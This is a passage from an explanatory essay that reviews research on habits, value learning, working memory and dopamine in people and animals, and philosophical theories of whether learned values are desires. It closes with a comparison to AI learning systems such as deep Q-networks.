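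The tail of the striatum is also a different region from the dorsolateral striatum, whose loss made overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again. Greenstreet and colleagues found dopamine responses to reward in the rear part of the dorsolateral striatum, just in front of the tail. They suggest that movement-related dopamine elsewhere in the striatum may carry action prediction errors too, and cite an experiment in which such activity declined as mice practised pressing a lever, as their account would predict.

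Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail also responds to threats, such as puffs of air and loud noises, and have proposed that it signals errors in predicting danger. Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses in the same region of the same mice when spots expanded rapidly on a screen overhead. Their stimulation was not aversive, and they think separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals. If the same neurons carried both, it would be hard to call the signal value-free, since danger depends on how bad an outcome is.

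The signal also matches only half of the habit rule. The other half lowers the strengths of the actions not taken, which requires negative errors. The team never saw dopamine in the tail dip when a mouse moved, and their model uses only positive errors. A useful test would be whether dopamine dips when an animal fails to perform a habitual action, as Collingwood predicts it should.

Greenstreet and colleagues qualify the term "value-free". The mice first turned toward the correct port because it brought water, and repetition then preserved that choice. The links in the tail therefore reflect what was valuable over the long run, even though no reward strengthened them directly. Such a system might exist because it keeps a reliable response stable when rewards fluctuate for a while. But the links are not estimates of value, because missing rewards alone would not weaken them.

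### Habit models applied to people

No comparable recording exists from the human striatum. In monkeys, the dopamine neurons that project to the corresponding region do not respond to differences in reward outcome either. The links stored in that region can last more than 100 days without reward. The researchers who recorded the neurons interpreted their activity as a response to what the monkeys saw, not to how the monkeys moved.

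Collingwood, supervised by Bogacz, looked for action prediction errors in existing data from mice and people. In mice, action prediction errors described Greenstreet's recordings from the tail of the striatum better than reward prediction errors did. The human data came from Hardwick's experiment, in which people who had practised for four days often pressed the old key when they had little time. Collingwood modelled each choice as a race in which support for every key builds up until one reaches a threshold. The rate of build-up can change partway through a trial, so a fast habit can favour the old key before slower goal-directed control favours the new one. For most participants, the model that fit best was one in which the habit had developed from action prediction errors.

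This evidence is indirect because reward and repetition went together in Hardwick's training, so the comparison depends heavily on how well each model captures the details of people's errors and reaction times. Collingwood recommends testing the models on data collected for the purpose.

Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, applied a similar model outside the laboratory, to how long 2,696 Twitter users waited between posts, treating Likes as the reward. The model came from research on how fast rats press levers. Its habit component repeats the user's recent average waiting time, whatever the response to the posts, while its model-free component shortens the wait when recent posts have received more Likes. The two components together described the data better than either alone, and a preregistered analysis of a second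 group of users confirmed this. People who posted more often appeared more habitual. Younger people and women responded more to Likes, while older people and men relied more on habit.

In this model, as in Miller's, learned values drive the part of behaviour that is not habit. But a steady rate of posting can have many causes besides repetition, such as a job that involves posting or a regular commute with nothing else to do. Half of the users in the second group also averaged about one Like per post or fewer, which gave them little reward to learn from and could make them look habitual.

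## Whether people's choices in simple reward tasks need learned values

Even when people are not acting out of habit, they may not need learned values to choose well in a simple task. Someone who presses the left key for a picture of a cat and sees the word "correct" can remember that left was correct and press it when the picture appears again. A Q-learner with a learning rate close to 1 would make the same choice, so a researcher who fits a Q-learning model may conclude that this person learns values very quickly.

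### Learning two pictures or six

In *How much of reinforcement learning is working memory, not reinforcement learning?*, Collins and Frank (2012) designed a task to separate the two explanations. People saw one picture at a time and pressed one of three keys. Each picture had one correct key, which stayed the same for the whole block, and the feedback was always truthful. The number of pictures in a block varied from two to six.

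Working memory, which people use to hold a phone number in mind while they dial it, keeps only a few items for a short time. A table of Q-values has no such limit, and the update for one picture doesn't depend on how many others are in the block. A Q-learner should therefore improve as much from each appearance of a picture in a block of six as in a block of two.

People's choices were close to perfect almost at once when they had two pictures to learn, but improved gradually when they had six. They also did worse on a picture when more trials had passed since they last saw it. A pure Q-learning model could not reproduce this pattern, even when Collins and Frank gave it a separate learning system for each number of pictures.

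Their solution was a model that combines a fast working memory with a slower component that learns values. Suppose each key starts at 1/3, because one key in three is correct. After one correct press, the working-memory entry for that key jumps to 1, while a Q-value with a learning rate of 0.1 rises only to 0.4. The working-memory entry then fades. If it moves a tenth of the way back to 1/3 on each trial, it will be about 0.73 after five other pictures, while the Q-value will still be 0.4. The model also relies less on working memory when a block has more pictures than a person can hold in mind.

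Researchers who don't account for working memory can draw the wrong conclusions about who learns well and why. *Linking reinforcement learning, working memory, and choice dynamics to age and symptoms* describes a study in which people with schizophrenia seemed worse at learning from reward, but differences in working memory explained the whole deficit.

Drug studies have the same problem. In *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) gave this task to 100 people and measured how fast each person's striatum makes dopamine. People who made dopamine faster relied more on working memory. Sulpiride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, made people rely less on working memory. Methylphenidate (Ritalin), which prolongs dopamine's effects, seemed to speed up the slow component in people who made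 dopamine faster, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

In *Dopamine's role in learning may be broader than previously thought* (Dolan, 2025), Westbrook says that "the effective learning rates were tiny once working memory was factored out". This weakens the evidence from Pessiglione's drug experiment, because the drugs may have changed how well people remembered recent outcomes as well as how they learned values.

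### Mistakes that people stop avoiding

For years researchers assumed that the slow component was reinforcement learning. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) tested this assumption on seven datasets with 594 people, including children as young as eight and patients with schizophrenia.

The test uses people's mistakes. Each picture has one correct key and two wrong ones. Whenever someone pressed a wrong key, Collins counted how often that person had already pressed it for that picture, and how often they had pressed the other wrong key. People who learn from failure should tend to press the wrong key they have tried less often.

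Suppose key 2 is correct for the cat, and someone has pressed key 1 twice and key 3 never. With a learning rate of 0.1, three possible versions of the slow component give these strengths:

| Slow component | Key 1, wrong twice | Key 3, never tried | More likely next mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.27 | 0.33 | Key 3 |
| Q-learning that ignores failures | 0.33 | 0.33 | Either |
| Association that ignores outcomes | 0.46 | 0.33 | Key 1 |

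With small sets of pictures, people clearly avoided their earlier mistakes. With six pictures, this avoidance disappeared in four of the five datasets with blocks of that size. In two datasets it reversed late in learning, and people tended to repeat whichever mistake they had made more often. Random responding can't explain the lost avoidance, because enough randomness to hide it would also have made people much less accurate than they were.

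People still use working memory to some extent with six pictures, and it steers them away from recent mistakes. This avoidance disappears only if something else pulls them back toward those mistakes. Q-learning that ignores failures doesn't provide that pull, because it gives the two wrong keys equal strength. The best-fitting model instead paired working memory with an association between picture and key that grows stronger after every press, right or wrong. It fitted better than the models with Q-learning in all six datasets with truthful feedback.

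This association is close to the habit strength in Miller's theory, though here pressing a key strengthens its association without weakening those of the other keys. Outcomes can also affect how much the association grows. In the best-fitting model, a wrong press can strengthen it less than a correct one does, but never weakens it.

When feedback is always truthful, people have little reason to average over many outcomes, so Collins also analysed a version in which the correct key brought positive feedback on only 92% or 77% of trials. The same kind of model fit the data from 34 people best, but its working-memory component could now average over several trials, using the same update rule as Q-learning with forgetting added. The result counts against a slow, unlimited store of values, but the fast working-memory component is still a kind of value learner.

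### How repetition can imitate value learning

Collins also simulated a choice between two options, one rewarded more often than the other. The associative component alone performed at chance. But when it shared control equally with a working memory that held only the last outcome of each option, it came to favour the better option, and did so more strongly when the reward rates differed more, as a Q-learner does.

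Working memory starts this process by favouring an option that has just been rewarded. The simulated person then chooses the better option more often, and each choice strengthens the association. In Greenstreet's model of mice, an actor-critic system started the repetition in a similar way.

Many experiments on reward learning offer only two options, which makes it hard to tell whether people use learned values. Each situation has only one possible mistake, so researchers can't check which of two mistakes people prefer. They can fit a Q-learning model well, get a plausible learning rate, and look for matching signals in the brain, even if the person combined a short memory with a tendency to repeat earlier choices.

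Collins does not rule out value learning. A model that combined working memory, association and Q-learning also reproduced the pattern of mistakes, although it fitted these data less well than the model without Q-learning. Q-learning might contribute more in other tasks. Truthful feedback might also discourage people from using Q-learning, but Collins doubts this because researchers usually think of reinforcement learning as operating outside deliberate control.

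### Surprise tests without feedback

The best evidence for value learning in this task comes from what people remember later. In *The Tortoise and the Hare* (Collins, 2018), 85 students learned pictures in sets of three or six, did an unrelated task for about 11 minutes, and then took a surprise test, without feedback, on 54 of the pictures. There were too many pictures, and the delay was too long, for working memory to help.

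During learning, the students had done better with sets of three. On the test, they did better with pictures from sets of six. Reward prediction errors can explain this reversal if working memory contributes to what people expect. Suppose someone already remembers the correct key, so that working memory predicts a reward of 1, while the Q-value is still 1/3. If working memory has a weight of 0.8 in a small set and 0.4 in a large one, the errors after a correct press are:

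small set: 1 − (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/3) = 0.13

large set: 1 − (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 0.40

The slow component learns three times as much from the same reward in the large set because the reward is more surprising. Collins's 2025 model has no such link between its components, so it does not explain why pictures from large sets are easier to remember. A repetition rule might explain this if working memory also made the *action* less surprising, but nobody has tested that in this task.

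The students' mistakes on the same test are harder to reconcile with value learning. When students had made one mistake more often than the other during learning, only 27% of their errors on the test were the mistake they had made less often. For a learner that avoids unrewarded keys, that share should be more than half. Some students may have consistently preferred certain keys, which would produce the same mistakes in both phases, but their errors look more like the result of repetition than of value.

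In *Neural Index of Reinforcement Learning Predicts Improved Stimulus–Response Retention* (2023), Rac-Lubashevsky, Cremer and colleagues repeated the surprise test with 86 people and sets of one to five pictures. The larger the set, the better people remembered the correct keys. An electrical signal of reinforcement learning, recorded at the scalp, was also stronger in larger sets and predicted which keys people would remember.

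They added a second test that people cannot solve by associating each picture with a key. Correct presses had earned one or two points, and some pictures had earned two points more often than others. People now saw two pictures and had to choose the one that had earned more. Dolan reports that participants in a similar test by Westbrook and colleagues generally did well.

People therefore retain something about reward. But this test measures how good a *picture* was (a state value, V(s)), not how good it was to press a particular key (an action value, Q(s,a)). A critic could learn state values without the person storing any action values. People may also just remember winning two points for the banana.

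### Predicting choices among four options

Collins compared models that researchers had written by hand, so a better version of Q-learning might still explain the data. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by replacing parts of a Q-learning model with artificial neural networks, which can learn almost any rule from enough data.

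The team collected more than 600,000 choices from 862 people. Four pictures stayed on screen throughout a block of 150 trials, and choosing one earned between 1 and 100 points. The number of points for each picture drifted over time. The team fitted every model to data from most of the participants and then measured how well it predicted the choices of 86 others.

| Model | What it can use to evaluate the latest reward | Choices predicted |
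|---|---|---|
| Best Q-learning model | The chosen option's old value, with a fixed update rule | 60.6% |
| Flexible Q-learning | The chosen option's old value, with any update rule | 60.8% |
| Context model | The old values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Memory model | A separate memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | Anything in the history of choices and rewards | 68.3% |

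Guessing would have predicted 25%. The best Q-learning model was a strong baseline because the team had chosen it from many variants and it included forgetting and a tendency to repeat the last choice.

The flexible version kept the structure of Q-learning but let a neural network learn the update as any function of the reward and the old value. It did not predict choices significantly better, and the function it learned was nearly linear, like the ordinary Q-learning rule. If people did rely on a single running value for each option, the standard rule would be about the best description of how they update it. The problem must therefore lie in the assumption that they rely on such a value.

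The context model improved on this by taking the other options into account. Fifty points may be a good result when the alternatives seem to be worth 10, but a poor one when they seem to be worth 90. The memory model went further by separating what people remember from the values they use to choose. It predicted choices as well as a recurrent network, a neural network that carries information from trial to trial. This network had almost no restrictions on how it used the past.

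Eckstein and colleagues found no prediction errors for the chosen option in the memory model. The model converted the latest reward directly into a value, without using the option's old value. This conversion changed over time, so the same 60 points could produce a high or a low value, depending on how far the block had progressed and how generous the game had been. Some parts of the memory tracked the last few rewards, while others tracked the whole history.

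People were also more likely to stay with an option when its rewards were rising than when they were falling. The context and memory models reproduced this preference, while both Q-learning models predicted the opposite. Suppose an option starts with a value of 50, and the learning rate is 0.5. If it pays 40 and then 60, its Q-value will be 52.5. If it pays 80 and then 60, its Q-value will be 62.5. A Q-learner is more likely to stay with the option in the second case because the earlier reward was larger.

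The team fitted one network to the whole population, so some of the network's advantage could come from recognising different types of player rather than describing how each person learns. Further analyses suggested that this does not explain the main result. The game may also have favoured people who attend to the latest reward. Random noise usually moved a payment by only a few points, so one recent payment was a good guide to the next. People may average more when individual rewards are less reliable.

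### Models that a computer wrote

A neural network can predict people's choices well without making it clear how they choose. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for models that people can read. The researchers' system uses a language model to write and repeatedly edit short programs, first to improve their predictions of behaviour and then to simplify them. They applied it to five datasets from humans, monkeys, rats and flies. The human data came from the same kind of four-option game, and Eckstein worked on both papers, so the two studies are not fully independent.

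At first, the programs for the human data seemed to update the chosen option's value by a prediction error, as Q-learning does. The team then removed one operation at a time to see which ones mattered, and found that the program could replace the chosen option's old value with the latest reward. The values of the other three options still moved gradually toward an average of recent rewards.

Under these two rules, a larger earlier reward from an option can make a person more likely to leave it. Suppose someone chooses option A twice and gets 70 points and then 60. A's value is now 60. If the first reward had been 90, A's value would still be 60, but the average of recent rewards would be higher. The values of the other options would then have drifted further upward, making the person more likely to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the data. A high reward on the last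 trial made people repeat their choice, while high rewards for the same choice two to ten trials earlier made them more likely to switch. This could also explain the preference for rising rewards.

In some of the programs, a single different choice erased the tendency to repeat. This is a problem for theories in which every choice strengthens a habit, because they predict that people who have chosen an option many times in a row will be especially likely to return to it after trying something else. In the data, the likelihood of returning rose with the length of the run up to about five choices, then fell. The repetition in this game therefore looks more like a short-lived preference than a habit that builds up slowly.

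Kasenberg and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses, since different mechanisms can produce the same choices. The programs for other species differed from the human one. Those for flies kept a rule driven by prediction errors, and those for monkeys kept values that tracked average reward. In a rat version of the two-step task, the programs usually contained both model-free and model-based values, but removing the model-free values had little or no effect on how well the programs predicted the rats' choices. We therefore can't assume that the human result holds for the animals in which researchers recorded dopamine.

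### Which kinds of value learning remain

Replacing an old value with the latest reward is, strictly speaking, Q-learning with a learning rate of 1:

Q ← Q + 1 × (r − Q) = r

But cached values are a candidate for habits because they are estimates built from many experiences, and a value of this kind loses all trace of a hundred good results after one bad one. Overwriting also can't fully explain the results in the four-option game, because the standard model could use a learning rate of 1 and still predicted choices poorly. It had no way for earlier rewards to affect choices except through the value of the option that produced them.

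The better models still learn from reward and choose by comparing values. Kasenberg's programs keep a running average of recent rewards, which is close to a value for the whole situation. In Eckstein's memory model, the main memory variable rises a little after a large reward and falls a little after a small one. This gradual learning in both models changes how people judge their options instead of giving each option its own long-term average.

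Direct policy learning, which Fox and Loewenstein argue still depends on value, would not explain Collins's results. An actor trained by reward prediction errors should weaken the tendency to press a key that has just failed, but the slow component in Collins's model strengthens it. If people rely on that component when they have too much to remember, neither Q-values nor an ordinary actor-critic explains their choices in those cases.

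All of these experiments study new learning over short periods. People saw each of Collins's pictures about 10 to 15 times, and Eckstein's game restarted with new pictures after 150 choices. Hardwick's participants, by contrast, practised for four days. People could learn a new task mostly through working memory and still build up cached values over weeks of practice. Testing this would require varying reward and repetition separately for much longer than anyone has in these tasks.

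## Whether a learned value can be a desire

Suppose that long practice does build up cached values in the brain, and that these values produce habits. They might still be desires. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues explain that researchers matched habits with model-free algorithms because psychology and computer science had drawn similar lines between acting on past reward and acting on knowledge of outcomes. Neither line mentions desire, so the conclusion that cached values are not desires needs its own argument. It can be put in three premises:

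1. A desire is for something, such as a pellet. A cached value does not record what the reward was.
2. A desire combines with beliefs to produce action. A cached value favours the same action whatever the agent believes.
3. A desire stops driving an action when the outcome loses its appeal. A cached value keeps driving it until new experience lowers the value.

### Testing the premises

A cached value is, in a sense, about something. A Q-value for grinding coffee beans is about grinding, so it could be a desire to grind. But people usually want to grind beans for the sake of the coffee, and the Q-value would be just as high in someone who had forgotten what the beans were for. If it is a desire, it is one to grind for its own sake, which few coffee drinkers have. The value of a state also doesn't specify what is desired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if Nora desires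 tea, there is a fact about what would satisfy her, such as drinking a cup soon rather than owning one and never drinking it. A value of 0.9 for being in a café does not determine whether tea or cake would satisfy anyone.

The premise about belief has wide support. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* says that part of the function of desires is to motivate action in combination with beliefs, and gives this as an example of what theories of mental function explain. But cached values may be able to do this too. In the two-step task, a player who plans combines beliefs about where each character leads with values for the coloured boxes, which the player has learned from wins and losses by the ordinary prediction-error rule. If the player were told that character A now always leads to blue, A would take on blue's value at once, because the player would combine the new belief with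 the cached value. Q-values for single actions do not combine with beliefs in this way, because each is already the value of a particular action. The premise therefore counts against treating the values that are supposed to produce habits as desires, but it does not count against every value that the brain might cache.

The premise about lost appeal is too strong. Rats that had only tried a drink when thirsty kept working for it after their thirst had gone, although they knew which action earned which drink. If a desire had to follow every change in the body immediately, these rats would not have been acting on a desire, even though they were planning. More plausibly, a desire follows what the animal has learned about the outcome, so a rat that has found out that the drink is no longer good should stop working for it. Q-values fail even this weaker test, because they change only after the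 rat has pressed the lever and been disappointed.

### Preferences without beliefs

In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett holds that a state can be like a desire without working with beliefs. Spurrett treats *preferences*, states that rank the available actions according to the situation, as a minimal kind of desire. Animals need such a ranking because their body parts have several uses. A dog cannot walk and scratch with the same leg at once, so it needs some way to select between them, and an animal that selects by expected benefit will do better.

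Spurrett uses model-free learning as evidence that such a ranking can work alone. An algorithm with no model of its surroundings can learn to choose well, so preferences could have evolved before beliefs. The algorithm does have to recognise its current state, but Spurrett doesn't count this as a belief, because a belief has to be available when the thing it represents is absent. Sea slugs can learn from reward to some extent, but nobody has found behaviour in them that requires stored representations of this kind.

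This shows that a cached value can do one thing a desire does, which is rank options by what they are worth. However, Spurrett describes preferences both as rankings of actions and as approximate expected utilities, and not every ranking consists of expected utilities. The actor in an actor-critic ranks actions without storing how much reward to expect from any of them. A repetition habit ranks them by how often the animal has taken each one. If any ranking were enough, the driver's tendency to turn toward the old house would be a preference for turning left. The theory therefore needs the appeal to expected utility to distinguish wanting from mere habit.

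### The man who turns on radios

To show that a tendency to act is not enough for desire, the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that makes him turn on a radio whenever he sees that one is off. The man does not want to hear music, news or any other sound. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies calls him Radioman and adds that he takes no pleasure in the thought of turning on radios.

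Radioman is a harder case for the action theory of desire than the woman who stutters. Desiring something is widely defined as being disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. Radioman meets this definition because he presses whichever button he believes will turn the radio on. Yet turning on radios seems pointless even from his own point of view.

Smithies turns this reaction into an argument. Desiring something for its own sake always gives a person some reason to pursue it, but Radioman has no reason to turn on radios, so he does not desire to. Supporters of the action theory must accept that Radioman has a desire, though a very odd one. But they can deny, as several philosophers do, that desires always give reasons, so the case does not refute their theory.

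A repetition habit is even less like a desire than Radioman's state is. Radioman would look for another button if the usual one were broken, but the driver who turns left out of habit would not look for another way to the old house if the left turn were blocked.

Adding a cached value does not obviously help. Suppose Radioman once worked in a shop where he earned a tip for every radio he turned on, and his brain still gives the action a value of 0.9. The value explains his behaviour, but if he knows that nobody will tip him now, turning on the radio seems as pointless as it did without the cached value.

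### Desire as what drives learning

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) is named for desire's links to action, pleasure and reward. Schroeder argues that the link to reward is the essential one. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder's strongest objection to the theory that the link to action is essential is that intentions and habits motivate action too, so motivating action cannot be what makes something a desire.

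Schroeder instead holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder developed this *reward theory* in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). In one of their examples, an inexperienced dancer named Juan steps back as his partner approaches, and the partner smiles. If the smile makes Juan's brain release a positive learning signal, he will be more likely to take that step again, and the smile has acted as a reward. In that case, Juan desires the smile, probably as a sign of something he wants for its own sake, such as approval.

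Juan's desire is whatever makes his partner's approval count toward the reward, r, in the prediction error. The values V(s) and V(s′) are estimates he has learned because he has that desire. Schroeder identifies the desire with a lasting arrangement in the brain by which thinking of or perceiving approval would contribute to the error signal. The desire cannot be the signal itself, because the signal lasts a moment and disappears when Juan fully expects the smile, while he may want approval for years, even when asleep.

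One advantage of the reward theory is that it separates the strength of a desire from its effects. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a parent does more for a child when in a good mood than when tired, but does not seem to want the child's welfare any less when tired. The theory can explain this because what counts as a reward need not change with mood.

The theory also has the strange consequence that a creature that could never move or feel anything could desire sunny days, as long as it could represent them and they drove its learning. Anyone who accepts this has to think that science can discover what desire is, as chemistry discovered what water is, even when the result sounds wrong.

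The step from reward to desire is also questionable. The review explains that a reward in the ordinary sense is something a person wants and receives, usually for having done something, while in learning theory it is whatever strengthens behaviour. Schroeder equates the two, so a theory of reinforcement can also be a theory of what people want. The reviewer doubts this equation because reinforcement can happen without any awareness of having earned something. Lauria and Deonna go further and list the idea that the reward system is the key to desire as one of the field's dogmas.

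### Desire as expected reward

Pober (2025), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system but thinks they chose the wrong states. The system tracks both received and expected reward. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with a state of the part that registers received reward. Pober instead identifies a desire for something with the system's expectation that it will be rewarding.

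Two examples motivate the change. Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the thought of them disgusting. She tries them to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one as an adult, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Most people would say that Marge did not want frog legs before she tried them and that Homer wanted the Milky Way. If desire depends on what turns out to be rewarding, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer did not want the Milky Way.

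Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken, and did not know that frog legs do. Homer wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. Pober accepts that this is a possible account of the two cases, and rests the theory on a different argument, about timing:

1. The main role of a desire is to cause a person to try to get something, which has to happen before they get it.
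2. The system registers a reward only when it arrives, but it can register an expected reward as soon as there is a sign of it.
3. The momentary desire that moves someone to act must therefore be activity in the part that expects reward.
4. A lasting desire is the state that becomes active in a momentary one, as a bulb does when someone switches it on. So lasting desires belong to the same part.

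The last step is questionable because a lasting state can cause an action without being active at the time. Homer's brain once treated the taste of a Milky Way as a reward and so learned to expect reward from the wrapper. That expectation now moves his hand. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that the desire caused the action by training the expectation. But the bar is no longer rewarding to Homer, so on their theory he has lost the desire that trained him, and none of his current desires explains why he wants this particular bar unless they attribute a false belief to him. Pober's account explains this case more simply.

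Pober's theory comes much closer than the original to making a learned value a desire. If Homer expects a reward of 1, gets 0, and has a learning rate of 0.1, his expectation falls only to 0.9. If the expectation were a cached value, he would want the next bar almost as much as the first. Real disappointments often reduce desire faster than that, which suggests that people's expectations also draw on what they know about the food they just tasted.

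Under Pober's definition, a monkey desires juice if its reward system responds to signs of juice, but its brain must also contain a real association between the sign and the juice. A cached value lacks this association, because in ordinary temporal-difference learning the light only acquires a value of 1, and nothing records that juice follows. The rats that approached the salt lever as soon as they lacked salt seem to have associated the lever with salt in the way Pober requires.

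Arpaly and Schroeder had already rejected expected reward because a prediction can be true or false and a desire cannot. Philosophers say that beliefs and desires have opposite *directions of fit*. If a belief doesn't match the world, the person should change the belief, but if a desire doesn't match the world, the person has some reason to change the world. Pober replies that this is a difference in how people use the two states, and that their content can be the same. Someone can believe that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also want it to be. If it rains, they should give up the belief, but they don't have to give up the desire.

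The reply shows that a desire can represent something that turns out false, but part of the difficulty remains. An expected reward is used much like a belief, because each prediction error corrects it to fit what happened. Pober would have to say that experience should also correct desires in this way, as it corrects Homer's when he stops buying Milky Ways.

Both versions of the reward theory identify desire with the states of whichever brain system does what desires are known for, chiefly causing intentional action. If no single system did this, desire would be like jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, and the method would require scientists to give up the concept. Pober thinks the idea that the brain processes and predicts reward values is still safe, even if researchers dispute which structures do it. That is optimistic, since Jeong and colleagues challenged the prediction-error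 theory itself, and other experiments suggest that planning, Pavlovian cues and repetition can each drive behaviour.

### Addiction and blame

Which of the two reward theories is true affects how much blame people deserve for what they do when addicted. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that people deserve praise or blame for actions that come from their intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. They also hold that an addictive drug makes the brain expect more reward than the drug delivers, without changing how rewarding the drug is.

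Suppose a drug brings a reward of 1, but the brain of someone addicted to it always expects 3. On the original theory, the person desires the drug with a strength of 1 and the rest of the urge comes from a faulty prediction, so they are less to blame than someone who acts on an equally strong urge that is all desire. On Pober's theory, the expectation is the desire, so the desire has a strength of 3 and the person no longer has this excuse. Pober adds that there are probably other reasons to blame addicted people less.

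In ordinary learning, an expectation of 3 would fall toward 1 with each dose, so the drug must also interfere with this correction. Arpaly and Schroeder point to the flood of dopamine that drugs cause. But the evidence comes from Berridge and Robinson, who attribute the urge to incentive salience rather than a mistaken prediction. Pober acknowledges restating their findings in terms of expected reward. If Berridge and Robinson's interpretation is right, neither reward theory can easily account for the extra urge, and the argument about blame would need a new description of what addiction changes.

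### Whether hunger is a desire

Philosophers disagree about what a hungry person desires. Schroeder holds that the person wants steady levels of blood sugar and other bodily quantities for their own sake, and wants food only as a means to them. The reviewer of Schroeder's book objects that a hungry child reaching for a roll surely wants the roll for its own sake. Matthen (2024) argues in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* that hunger is a desire to eat that does not derive from any other desire, which is closer to common sense. On this view, hunger feels like a desire to eat, and its role is to help the body keep up its supply of energy.

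In *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, Butlin (2017) distinguishes desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food, and objects that Schroeder's reward theory does not distinguish them sharply. Butlin argues partly from experiments on incentive learning, which he takes to show that desires and drives affect action in different ways. For example, Balleine's full rats kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the food flap. Fullness had directly changed their approach to food, while their pressing still depended on what they had learned about the food when they were hungry.

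Matthen could accept all of this and still call hunger a desire, so the experiments do not settle how to use the word. But they show that an animal's evaluation of an outcome can differ from its current bodily need.

The rat's evaluation of sugar water is learned and stored, as cached values are. If a rat desires sugar water after learning how good it is when the rat is thirsty, then a learned value is at least part of that desire. But that value is attached to the drink, and a belief connects the drink with the lever. A Q-value combines the drink's worth and the lever's effect into one number for pressing the lever.

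### Pleasure in the thought of something

On the simplest hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to have happened. Smithies objects with the case of Charlotte, who wants to see an unusual sport again, but only while she doesn't know whether she will get the chance. As soon as she believes she will, she loses interest. She has a desire, but would never be pleased to learn that it was going to be satisfied.

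Smithies therefore proposes that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure about it when one imagines it happening, or displeasure when one imagines it not happening. On this view, Charlotte wants to see the game because she enjoys imagining it. The theory also allows for desires that never lead to action. Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are imaginary creatures that cannot behave in any way but care a great deal about the weather. Smithies thinks they can want sunshine, because they enjoy imagining it.

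On this theory, a cached value is not a desire, because it can guide action without imagination or pleasure. In Berridge's rats, extra dopamine raised motivation but not signs of pleasure. Smithies compares these rats to Radioman and thinks they were probably motivated to eat the food without desiring it. But Berridge measured the rats' reactions to the taste of food, which do not show how they felt about food they were imagining, if they imagined it. Smithies accepts that animals without imagination have no desires, although they can still like and dislike things.

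The theory also excludes some states that people ordinarily call desires, such as wanting to do one's duty while taking no pleasure in the thought of it. Smithies replies that a person in this state acts because they believe the act is right, without desiring to do it. This reply is consistent, but it means giving up the common view that every action requires a desire.

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers summarises a related theory from the book *Explaining Our Actions* (2025). When people consider doing something, they imagine the result, and evaluative networks in the brain respond with some pleasure or displeasure. This feeling becomes part of the representation of the result, and the representation and feeling together are the desire. Carruthers distinguishes these *affective* desires from goals, which philosophers often confuse with them. For example, someone can have the goal of finishing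 a tax return without feeling any pleasure at the prospect.

Carruthers also thinks that desires can be correct or incorrect, because pleasure represents how good something is for the organism. This removes the main objection to identifying desire with a prediction. Since pleasure in this theory can be unconscious, as when the gut signals sugar to the brain, the pleasure in a desire could be a learned value. But the value would have to be attached to a represented action or outcome, and a bare number for pressing a lever is not attached to one.

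### Four states and their verdicts

A rat pressing a lever for food can have all four states that matter here: a reward signal in its brain when it eats a pellet, a cached Q-value for pressing, a tendency to press that has grown with repetition, and a model-based goal, in which it represents the pellet as worth getting and knows that pressing brings one. Few of these philosophers discuss all four, so most of the verdicts below come from applying their definitions. Haas's theory counts the most states as desires, because it holds that assigning reward or expected value to something is desiring it.

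| Theory | Reward signal | Cached Q-value | Repetition habit | Model-based goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action theory, with belief | No | No | No | Yes |
| Schroeder; Arpaly and Schroeder | The lasting state behind it is a desire | No, it results from desire | No | Only if it serves something that counts as a reward |
| Pober | No, it comes too late | Close, but needs a link to the pellet | No | Yes, if the reward system expects the pellet to be rewarding |
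| Haas | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spurrett | No, but it implies a preference | Yes, a minimal one | No, if preferences must track expected benefit | Yes |
| Smithies | No | No | No | Only if the rat enjoys imagining the pellet |
| Carruthers | No, though it may be pleasure | Only as pleasure attached to a represented action | At most an urge to act | Only with pleasure attached |

None of the theories counts a habit built by repetition alone as a desire. If the driver's left turn comes from a cached value instead, whether the driver has a desire depends on the theory. Even on Haas's theory, the driver would only desire to turn left at that junction. The driver would desire to be at the old house only if their brain valued being there, and a high Q-value for the turn is no evidence that it does.

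## How far the comparison with AI systems goes

Engineers choose an AI system's learning rule and can inspect every number that training produces, whereas nobody can look up the value of a left turn in a driver's brain. Some AI systems act on Q-values, but many of the best known do not. This matters because several arguments about what AI systems want or feel start from the idea that they learn as brains do.

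### What three kinds of AI system store

A *deep Q-network* is an artificial neural network that estimates Q-values. The AI company DeepMind made the design famous by training such networks to play Atari games. The network takes in the screen and outputs an estimate for each possible action, and the program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training reduces the Q-learning error by adjusting connection weights throughout the network instead of one entry in a table. Deep Q-networks are about as close as AI comes to the 2005 theory of habits, since each output is a cached value and the system acts on it directly.

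An actor-critic agent can choose actions without its critic, so engineers can delete the critic once training ends. The critic may also use information the actor never has. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on maths problems. They gave the critic the correct answer and a solution, and hid both from the language model.

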